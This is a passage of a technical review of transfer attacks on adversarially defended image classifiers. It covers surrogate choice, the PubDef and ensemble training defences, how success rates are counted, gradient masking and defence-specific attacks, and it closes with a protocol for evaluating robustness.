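The type of network seems to matter less for attacks on adversarially trained models than for attacks between undefended ones. WideResNet-101-2 is convolutional and Swin-L is a transformer, yet MIM fools Swin-L almost as often as it fools ConvNeXt-L, which is also convolutional.

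BASES achieved the highest success rate on Swin-L, 12.55%. Its surrogates for this test included an adversarially trained Swin-B from the same researchers as Swin-L, with the same kind of defence. An attacker without a surrogate so similar to the target would probably do worse. Even with this surrogate, BASES succeeded about half as often as white-box AutoAttack.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the same pattern with nine attacks and 181 models. Their targets were 66 defended and 12 undefended classifiers on CIFAR-10, and 17 defended and 68 undefended ones on ImageNet. The table gives average error rates for VNI-FGSM, the attack in their set closest to MIM. The defended surrogate is the one with the median accuracy under AutoAttack.

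| Dataset and budget | Targets | No attack | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | undefended | 5.98% | 85.55% | 29.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | defended | 12.28% | 15.68% | 29.47% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | undefended | 24.22% | 58.16% | 34.84% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | defended | 28.34% | 30.01% | 36.41% |

These rates include mistakes the models make without an attack, so the attack's effect is its rate minus the rate in the "no attack" column. On defended ImageNet targets, the defended surrogate raises VNI-FGSM's effect from 1.67 points to 8.07. Djilani and colleagues found a similar result for MIM, although they used different models and counted differently.

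Newer attacks still transfer poorly from undefended surrogates to defended models. OPS transferred far better than MIM between undefended models, but at 4/255 it raises the error rate of defended ImageNet targets by only 3.67 points with undefended surrogates, compared with 6.77 points with the median defended surrogate.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations, which used only undefended surrogates, underestimated the threat to defended models by a factor of up to 3.73. This figure comes from CIFAR-10, where the best attack with a defended surrogate added 17.19 points and the best attack with undefended surrogates added 4.61.

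The robustness of the defended surrogate seems to have little effect on how well attacks transfer. Fenaux and colleagues chose ten CIFAR-10 surrogates, ranging from the least to the most robust, and compared each one's accuracy under AutoAttack with how well its adversarial images transferred. For all nine attacks, the correlation was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

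### Does secrecy help the defender?

An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended may pick the wrong surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker wants a high error rate and the defender a low one. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, if the attacker knows the target is defended, they choose a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender instead keeps the choice of model secret and uses an undefended one 21.53% of the time, the expected error rate falls slightly to 36.07%, whichever surrogate the attacker chooses.

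Keeping the defence secret therefore gains the defender 0.34 points. Across all the attacks and both datasets, the gain was at most 1.04 points, and it was zero in seven of 18 cases. Fenaux and colleagues take this as a sign that transparency can harm security, but an effect this small gives an owner little reason to hide the defence, and even less to run an undefended model a fifth of the time.

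### A conflicting result on undefended targets

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, agree that adversarially trained surrogates work better than standard ones against adversarially trained targets, but they found that these surrogates also work better against undefended targets. They adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet. For the transfer tests, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version.

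Their attack, MIG, keeps MIM's running sum but replaces the gradient with integrated gradients. To obtain these, the attacker computes the gradient at 20 brightness levels between a black image and the current one, averages the results and multiplies the average for each pixel by that pixel's value. With a budget of 16/255 and 2,000 images, the targets had these average accuracies:

| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
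|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The result agrees with the other two studies on adversarially trained targets but conflicts with them on standard targets (last column). Switching to adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of standard targets by 6 points, whereas Djilani and colleagues and Fenaux and colleagues found that it made the attack on such targets much weaker.

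The training budget may explain the difference. Awad and colleagues trained with a budget of only 2/255, using "free" adversarial training, which needs less compute because one backward pass updates both the weights and the perturbation. The resulting models are mildly robust. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 has 13.21% accuracy under white-box PGD at 4/255, while the one from RobustBench has 34.96% at the same budget under AutoAttack, a harder test. Awad and colleagues also gave their transfer attacks eight times the training budget. Djilani and colleagues used strongly robust surrogates and a small attack budget, and they describe research on mildly robust surrogates as complementary to their own.

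Awad and colleagues also claim that adversarially trained models are more vulnerable than standard models to attacks generated on other adversarially trained models, since 13.16% is lower than 26.58%. This comparison between columns is less reliable than one within a column because the averages don't correct for differences in clean accuracy. Adversarial training had already reduced clean accuracy to between 57% and 69% for their convolutional networks.

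### Smoother gradients and shared features

A transferred perturbation does the most damage when the target's gradient is large and points in a similar direction to the surrogate's. Adversarial training flattens the target's loss within the perturbation budget, which tends to shrink the gradient and so weaken attacks from any surrogate. It also changes the gradient's direction, so the choice of surrogate matters. Djilani and colleagues computed gradients for 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the gradients of defended targets aligned better with those of defended surrogates than with those of undefended ones, even across architectures.

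One explanation for this alignment is that the models rely on the same features. Suppose a model can identify an ostrich in a photograph by a faint feather texture with an amplitude of 2 grey levels and by the outline of the body, which differs from the background by 100 levels. A perturbation of 4 levels can reverse the texture completely, but it can reduce the outline's contrast only from 100 to 92, by brightening one side and darkening the other.

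During adversarial training, PGD keeps reversing the texture, so the network learns to give it little weight. An undefended network still uses it. The example then accounts for three of the results:

- A perturbation made on an undefended surrogate mostly attacks the texture, which a defended target ignores.
- A perturbation made on a defended surrogate attacks the outline. It lowers the evidence for "ostrich" in every model, but only a little, so it fools a defended target only on images that were already close to a class boundary.
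- On an undefended target, the same perturbation leaves much of the texture intact, and the target can still use it to recognise the ostrich.

The example also suggests why Awad and colleagues got a different result. A mildly robust surrogate may still use some of the texture, and a budget of 16 levels can reduce the contrast of the outline by a third, so the perturbation damages both texture and outline. None of these three studies tested this directly. A direct test would train surrogates of the same architecture with a range of budgets and use each to attack the same undefended targets.

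The LGV results support the view that the surrogate's robustness itself makes the difference. LGV starts from the adversarially trained surrogate but trains it further at a high learning rate, without adversarial images. Djilani and colleagues checked ten of the resulting networks and found that their accuracy under AutoAttack had dropped to 0%. LGV fooled the undefended ResNet-50 in 81.34% of cases and Swin-L in only 1.57%, much as if it had started from an undefended surrogate. The GHOST attack randomly varies the surrogate's skip connections without retraining it. The GHOST networks they checked kept an average accuracy of 51.54% under AutoAttack, and GHOST fooled Swin-L in 8.16% of cases.

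Awad and colleagues offer more direct but weaker evidence about features. They used integrated gradients to mark the pixels that most influenced a network's prediction. In an ostrich image, these pixels were on the head, body and legs for the adversarially trained DenseNet-121, and on feather texture and patches of background for the standard version. They illustrated this on selected images but did not measure it across the dataset. Similar architectures can also share features without adversarial training, and Awad and colleagues note that adversarial images from a standard DenseNet-121 transferred well to the larger DenseNet-201.

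### PubDef: training against public surrogates

If attackers mostly use models that they can download, a defender can download the same models and train against them. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) builds a defence on this idea. It assumes that the attacker can run any known attack on any public model and submit adversarial images, but can't train a surrogate or run an attack that needs many queries. The defender keeps the weights secret and relies on other measures, such as query limits, to stop other attacks.

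The defender minimises

L(f(x), y) + π₁L(f(x₁), y) + … + π_kL(f(x_k), y)

Here each xᵢ is a version of the training image x that the defender has altered by attacking a public model, and the weights πᵢ add up to 1. The formula resembles Mądry and colleagues' objective, but the altered images come from attacks on other models and don't change as the defended model learns, so the defender can generate them once, before training. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that training this way for 50 passes through the data takes about half as much computation as PGD adversarial training.

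Training against every public model would take a lot of computation. They found that the way a public model was trained mattered most, so they chose one model from each of four groups: ordinary training, L∞ adversarial training, L2 adversarial training, and training against image corruptions such as noise and blur. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they used three groups, because few public models for those datasets had L2 training. They used only PGD attacks in training. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the L2 model reduced accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption model reduced it by 31.7.

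To test the defence, they ran 11 attacks on 24 public models, half of them robustly trained, and reported accuracy under the most successful of the 264 attack-model combinations. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | Undefended | PGD adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
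| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef does better than adversarial training on both counts, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is close to the undefended model's. It also holds up against combinations not used in training. On ImageNet, accuracy was 70.6% under the attacks used in training and 63.0% under the worst of the others. On CIFAR-10, the difference was only 1.7 points. Attacking four public models at once was no more effective than attacking the best single one.

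On ImageNet, the adversarially trained comparison model's 36.2% accuracy under the best transfer attack looks surprisingly low next to the results in RobustBlack, where transferred images seldom fooled adversarially trained models. The comparison model appears to be the same ResNet-50 that MIM fooled in 1.68% of cases. Its accuracy under transfer is barely above its 34.96% under white-box AutoAttack. One possible reason is that the 24 public models included a very close relative of this model. If so, deploying a published defended model, or a near copy of one, makes transfer attacks almost as effective as white-box attacks.

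PubDef's main weakness is that it protects only against the attacker it assumes. White-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, the Square attack with 1,000 queries reduces it to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to each query, an existing defence against query-based attacks, closes most of this gap. Depending on the amount of noise, PubDef then reaches 75.6% to 79.8%, and the adversarially trained model reaches 76.5% to 78.9%.

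An attacker might also train a private surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that someone with enough money could assemble a training set, have people or the target itself label it, and perhaps bypass the defence, but they don't test this. If the target supplied the labels, this would be an adaptive transfer attack. A surrogate trained on PubDef's labels might learn class boundaries that none of the public models have, and the 264 attacks don't show how well adversarial images made with it would transfer. The tests also cover only L∞ perturbations, so PubDef's resistance to CW and EAD is unknown.

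## What does a success rate reveal about robustness?

A transfer attack that succeeds within its perturbation budget proves that the target is vulnerable, but a failure shows only that one attack, crafted on one surrogate, didn't work. Both conclusions depend on how many of the target's errors the attack caused, which published success rates often omit.

### One attack, several success rates

Suppose a classifier labels 620 of 1,000 unmodified images correctly, but only 560 after an attack. The attack corrects none of the 380 wrong labels, but it changes 40 of them to different wrong labels. Researchers could report this result in four ways.

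| What counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every wrong label | 440 / 1,000 | 44% |
| Every change of label | (60 + 40) / 1,000 | 10% |
| Wrong labels on images that were right before | 60 / 620 | 9.7% |
| The fall in accuracy | 62% − 56% | 6 points |

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, including mistakes the classifier would make without an attack. Djilani and colleagues count changes of label, so an attack that accidentally corrects a mistake is also a success.

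Testing only images that the classifier already gets right keeps ordinary mistakes out of the success rate, but it hides the clean accuracy. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), which proposes a defence that displaces random pixels and then removes noise, tests a ResNet-50 only on such images. The undefended network therefore has a clean accuracy of 100%, although a ResNet-50 normally gets about 76% on ImageNet. The defended network gets 98.3% on the same images, which probably corresponds to about 75% on unselected ones.

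### How much of the benchmark's 40% is ordinary error?

The choice of definition matters a great deal for the defended targets in the 2026 benchmark. Wang and colleagues attacked five of them with images made on an undefended ResNet-50, at a budget of 16/255:

- AT is an adversarially trained model.
- HGD removes noise from the image with a trained network, and won the defence contest at the 2017 NIPS conference.
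- RS (randomised smoothing) adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a majority vote.
- NRP uses a trained network to purify the image.
- DiffPure adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

The table gives the share of wrong labels under six untargeted attacks. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. The last row gives the lowest rate any untargeted attack in the benchmark achieved against each target.

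| Attack | AT | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.0% | 8.8% | 26.8% | 53.1% | 15.8% |
| BIM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MIM | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 86.7% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| Lowest of all | 38.4% | 1.4% | 26.2% | 15.3% | 8.4% |

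FGSM, BIM and MIM each have a success rate of about 40% against the adversarially trained model, but most of that is probably ordinary error, meaning images the model would misclassify without an attack. Wang and colleagues don't report the model's clean accuracy on these 1,000 images. Under the weakest attack, ADA, its error rate was 38.4%. Attacks rarely correct more labels than they spoil, so the ordinary error rate is unlikely to be much higher than that. It is also unlikely to be far lower, because MIM's success rate is less than one percentage point above BIM's on this model, compared with about 21 points on the undefended VGG-16. If the attacks had caused much of the 40%, the stronger one should have caused noticeably more errors.

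Other adversarially trained networks have similar error rates. The benchmark's model comes from a fast training method by Wong and colleagues. According to *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), they released a ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 4/255. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) lists five other ResNet-50s, whose clean accuracy falls from 73.73% to 54.53% as the training budget grows. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) gives the two smallest budgets as 0.5/255 and 1/255. If the budgets keep doubling, the network trained at 4/255 has 63.86% accuracy, or 36.1% error.

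If the model's ordinary error rate is 38.4%, FGSM adds 1.6 percentage points to it, BIM 1.3 and MIM 2.2. MIM then fools only 3.6% of the images the model originally got right. If the error rate is 36.1%, MIM adds 4.5 points and fools 7.0% of those images. In both cases, ordinary mistakes make up roughly nine tenths or more of the reported success rates.

This estimate could be too high. HGD misclassified only 1.4% of the ADA images, so they must be easier than ImageNet as a whole, and an adversarially trained model might also make fewer ordinary mistakes on them. Running the model once on the unmodified images would show whether the estimate is too high.

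Targeted success rates mostly exclude the model's ordinary mistakes, because these rarely land on the attacker's chosen label. In the benchmark's targeted tests on the adversarially trained model, OPS reached the chosen label in 45.2% of cases, while every other attack did so in at most 0.3%. The OPS figure needs replication, because OPS did better against all five defended targets than against any undefended target other than the surrogate.

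The stronger untargeted attacks cause many errors beyond the models' ordinary mistakes. OPS raises the adversarially trained model's error rate by at least 22 percentage points, and DRA raises it by at least 32. HGD's results vary even more, since it is nearly immune to BIM but fails almost completely against OPS.

### Budgets, alarms and the worst attack

A larger perturbation budget raises an attack's success rate on the same model. One of the adversarially trained networks that Awad and colleagues tested, a ResNet-101, has a clean accuracy of 61.50%. White-box PGD at five increasing budgets reduced its accuracy to 46.33%, 32.04%, 21.06%, 13.37% and 8.38%. The share of originally correct images that the network misclassified under attack rose from 25% to 86%.

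An alarm can lower the success rate without making the classifier more accurate. Suppose the classifier in the opening example gets an alarm that flags 200 of the attacked images, including 150 that the classifier would have mislabeled. The number of unflagged images with wrong labels falls from 440 to 290, so the success rate falls from 44% to 29%. But the number of images that receive their correct label also falls, from 560 to 510. The alarm will probably flag some unmodified images too.

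When several attacks are tested, the measured accuracy depends on how their results are combined. Suppose a classifier labels 620 of 1,000 images correctly, and each of three attacks causes it to misclassify 60 of those 620. Accuracy is 56% under each attack, so the average is also 56%. If all three attacks succeed on the same images, an attacker gains nothing by using more than one. If they succeed on 180 different images, accuracy under the worst attack for each image is only 44%. An attacker could achieve this by submitting all three versions of every image.

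A defence can have high average accuracy and still fail against particular attacks. The organisers of the NIPS contest ranked defences by their average accuracy over all submitted attacks, and the winner scored 95.3%. But *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that the winner's accuracy was as low as 11.8% against some of those attacks. Another entry, which randomly perturbed the image before classifying it, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack. Sitawarin and colleagues instead report accuracy under the most effective of their 264 combinations of attack and public model. Choosing the most effective combination separately for each image would give an equal or lower figure.

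### What a failed attack proves

Robust accuracy, R, is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. A transfer attack tries one perturbation per image. If A is the accuracy it leaves, then

R ≤ A

A second attack or a second surrogate can lower this upper bound but never raise it. In the opening example, robust accuracy is at most 56%, but it could be 50% or zero. Djilani and colleagues note that computing R exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore usually rely on attacks, and how tight the bound is depends on the strongest attack they try.

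A single successful attack shows that a defence can be bypassed, whereas *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that a defender has to show that no attack works. An attack counts as successful only if its images stay within the budget the defender claimed and the classifier labelled the originals correctly.

Transfer attacks are often too weak to test a modest robustness claim. If a defender claims 40% robust accuracy, a transfer attack that reduces accuracy to 55% doesn't disprove the claim, even if the true figure is zero. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and so usually can't disprove claims of less than roughly 50%. Newer methods such as OPS exceed that rate against many targets, but an attack still disproves a claim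 only if it reduces accuracy below the claimed figure.

An attack may also fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. The surrogate may be too different from the target, κ may be too low, or the target may resize or compress the image in a way the attacker didn't expect. Djilani and colleagues cite a study in which such preprocessing made attacks seven times less effective, until the researchers designed attacks to account for it.

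### Signs of gradient masking

A white-box attacker can always fall back on a surrogate. If transferred images nevertheless fool the target more often than a white-box attack does, the white-box attack has performed badly, most likely because the defence masks the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists this among five warning signs. The others are:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
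- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points around an image, finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

The list may not cover every case of masking. In particular, a transfer attack that does worse than the white-box attack doesn't rule out masking, because both attacks may be weak.

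The test with a very large budget is easy to apply to published results. The ECOC ensemble's designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can erase the image, so no classifier should do better than guessing. The designers took the decline in accuracy up to that budget as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded the opposite because accuracy had not reached zero.

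### One-step adversarial training

Adversarial training can produce gradient masking. Kurakin and colleagues adversarially trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, using one-step perturbations to save computation. They generated these perturbations with Step-LL, a version of FGSM that targets the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The network resisted one-step attacks, and iterative attacks transferred poorly, so the researchers concluded that it should resist transferred images in general.

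Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found that it didn't. They tested it and an Inception ResNet v2 they had trained the same way, both at a budget of 16/256. The table gives error rates on clean images and on Step-LL images computed with either the target's own weights or an undefended Inception v4. In the last column, the white-box attacker moves every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, then takes a Step-LL step with the other half.

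| Target | Clean | White-box | Transferred | White-box, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the white-box attack adds 4.6 points to the ordinary error rate, while the transferred attack adds 14.3. On the undefended networks, the white-box attack is the stronger of the two, as is normal. Adding a random start to the white-box attack is enough to reveal the weakness of the adversarially trained network. This raises the error rate above the 58.3% produced by two ordinary gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image is a worse first step than a random direction.

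Training against a one-step attack can reach a low loss in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no permitted perturbation causes a high loss. Alternatively, the loss can curve so sharply around each training image that the one-step attack picks a poor direction, although harmful perturbations still exist nearby. The training objective doesn't distinguish between these outcomes because it includes only the loss on images that the one-step attack finds.

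The measurements suggest that the trained network's loss curves sharply. Step-LL achieved about 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an undefended Inception v3, compared with 7% on the trained one. The trained network's gradients were also larger on average (0.17 compared with 0.10), so its loss hadn't simply become flat. Step-LL images made on the trained network were weak against other models too. The undefended Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of the images made on the undefended Inception v3.

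Adding the random start during training didn't solve the problem on MNIST. The resulting network was more than 90% accurate against the attack used in training, but only 18.0% accurate against PGD with 20 steps. Wong and colleagues later argued that a random start is vital to one-step training, and included it in the method used for the benchmark's adversarially trained model.

### Training on images from other models

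Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues responded with ensemble adversarial training, in which the network trains partly on adversarial images made on other, fixed networks. The network can't weaken those images by changing the shape of its own loss around the training images. Half the images in each batch are made with Step-LL, and their source switches at random between the current network and the fixed ones.

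They then attacked the trained networks with images made on three other models that were not used in training. They ran five attacks on each of these models and on all three together, for 20 combinations. The table gives the error rates, with the highest of the 20 in the last column.

| Target | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
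| One-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble training, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble training, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| One-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble training, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Without ensemble training, transferred images raise Inception v3's error rate 18.8 points above its clean error rate. Ensemble training with two fixed networks cuts that increase to 10.4 points, and a third fixed network lowers it only slightly more, to 9.2. For Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training cuts the increase from 14.7 points to 6.8.

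The ensemble networks do worse than the one-step networks against white-box Step-LL, partly because they were trained on fewer Step-LL images. Their higher error rate is also a sign of less gradient masking. Step-LL now achieves 13% to 18% of the iterative attack's loss, and a two-step attack beats a one-step attack with a random start, as expected.

But the ensemble networks are not robust to an attacker who has their weights. White-box iterative attacks and attacks with a random start fool them about as often as they fool the one-step networks. Ensemble training defends against transfer, much like PubDef, which later applied a similar idea to public models. Ensemble training would look like a general improvement in robustness if it were tested only on transferred images.

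### Restoring a usable gradient

Researchers who suspect gradient masking can try to recover a usable gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, offers a technique for each of the three types of masking it describes.

If a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, the attacker can run the image through that step normally but replace it with a smooth one when computing the gradient. Suppose the defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16, so a pixel of 100 reaches the classifier as 96. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 96 and uses it to decide whether to raise or lower the original 100, as if the rounding had changed nothing. After a few upward steps the pixel passes 104, the rounded value jumps to 112, and the classifier's output changes.

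If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the defence runs a long chain of computations whose gradient vanishes or explodes, the attacker searches over a different variable that maps to images the chain leaves unchanged.

The researchers tried these techniques on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, whose designers had all claimed white-box robustness. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Within the perturbation limits their designers had chosen, the attacks reduced four of the seven to 0% accuracy and the others to 5%, 9% and 55%. One of the four was the random resizing and padding that Xie and colleagues had combined with an ensemble-trained network to take second place in the NIPS contest.

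The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and their evaluation had included all five checks. A related method kept 15% accuracy at half the perturbation budget.

### Attacks designed for one defence

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included white-box attacks designed for the defence they proposed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined. Four of these (k-WTA, Odds, ECOC and ADP) are among the nine that Mahmood and colleagues tested with transfer attacks.

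The table compares the two kinds of evidence on CIFAR-10 for the first three. The white-box attacks had a budget of about 8/255. The last column gives accuracy under the adaptive MIM attack, which probably had a larger budget of about 13/255.

| Defence | Designers' claim | Defence-specific white-box attack | Transferred MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | 13.1% accuracy | 0% accuracy | 13.5% accuracy |
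| Odds | flags 71.4% of attacks | flags 0%, and every attack fools the classifier | 57.8% accuracy |
| ECOC | 57% accuracy | under 5% accuracy | 22.9% accuracy |

Because k-WTA makes the gradient at any single point useless, the successful attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. It also reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, so adding k-WTA had made adversarial training less effective. The designers had tested k-WTA against adversarial images made on an independently trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reply that such attacks are weak because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally.

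The noise test in Odds detects PGD images because the network is abnormally confident about them, and CW images because they lie so close to the class boundary that noise easily changes their label. To avoid both extremes, the attackers used PGD to give the altered image the same logits as an ordinary image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the test detected only 17% of the images, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. Averaging over the noise while matching the logits reduced detection to 0%.

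ECOC failed because its code applied a sigmoid function, which squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1, and then took logarithms, which together made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing those steps and using the CW logit margin reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts each, reduced it to below 5%.

The attackers improved their attack on ADP by changing how they optimised the existing loss function. The transferred MIM attack had already reduced ADP's accuracy to 14.7%.

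Transfer tests thus correctly indicated that k-WTA and ADP were weak, but they were badly misleading about Odds. Odds was the second most effective of the nine defences against transferred MIM images on CIFAR-10, yet it has no measurable robustness against an attacker who has its weights. The transfer result for ECOC should have raised suspicion because it was far below the 57% that the designers had measured with white-box attacks, although the difference in budget accounts for some of the gap.

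Odds might still be of some use to an owner who can keep the weights secret. An attacker without the weights could run the logit-matching attack on a surrogate, but none of these studies tested how well the resulting images would transfer. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues add that attacks that use only the target's labels can match gradient attacks if they run for long enough, so secret weights offer limited protection against someone who can send many queries.

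They also warn that no standard set of attacks can replace this work, because none of their methods would have broken all thirteen defences. They claim only that the designers' tests had not established robustness, not that the underlying ideas are worthless.

### Testing a defended classifier

Recent work has mostly tried to make transfer tests harder and more comparable. Djilani and colleagues tested attacks on current defended models at a small budget. They also looked at the top 20 defences on the RobustBench leaderboard and found that none of the designers had examined whether attackers could use their new model as a surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues exclude every surrogate from their targets, because attacking a surrogate with images crafted on it would be a white-box attack.

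Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as ordinary files before testing them, because several studies skip the rounding that this involves. They also ask researchers to use current model weights and to report the computation each attack needs. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues draw on a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues to advise researchers to plot accuracy against perturbation size, and not to treat a defence as robust merely because it neutralises images made on the undefended classifier.

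A test that takes all this into account could run as follows.

1. State the claim. Fix the norm, the budget, and what the attacker holds: training data, labels, scores or weights. Decide in advance how to count alarms.
2. Classify the unmodified images with the defended target and with an undefended version of it, and keep the label of every image.
3. Assemble varied surrogates: a convolutional network, a vision transformer, an adversarially trained model and, if the attacker may send queries, a network trained on the target's answers. Leave out copies of the target.
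4. Run MIM and a strong recent method such as OPS within the L∞ budget. If the claim covers other norms, run CW and EAD over a range of κ. Check that each attack works on its own surrogate, since otherwise its failure on the target means nothing.
5. Save the images as PNG files, reload them, confirm that they are still within the budget, and send them through the target's complete preprocessing. JPG compression changes pixel values, so test it separately.
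6. For each attack, count the images that go from right to wrong, stay right, stay wrong with the same label, move to another wrong label, or become right. Count alarms separately, on clean images too. Readers can then calculate any of the rival success rates.
7. Report each attack separately, then the accuracy under the worst attack for each image. Give the number of images: with 1,000, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points.
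8. Repeat the test at several budgets, up to one at which accuracy should collapse, and compare the results with random noise of the same size.
9. Run white-box PGD with many steps and several random starts, as well as a score-based or decision-based attack. If the transferred images or the query attack do better than PGD, look for gradient masking.
10. Design a white-box attack for this particular defence. Include every preprocessing step, average over any randomness, replace steps that break the gradient, and choose a loss that also gets past the alarm. Report the lowest accuracy from all the tests as an upper bound on robust accuracy.
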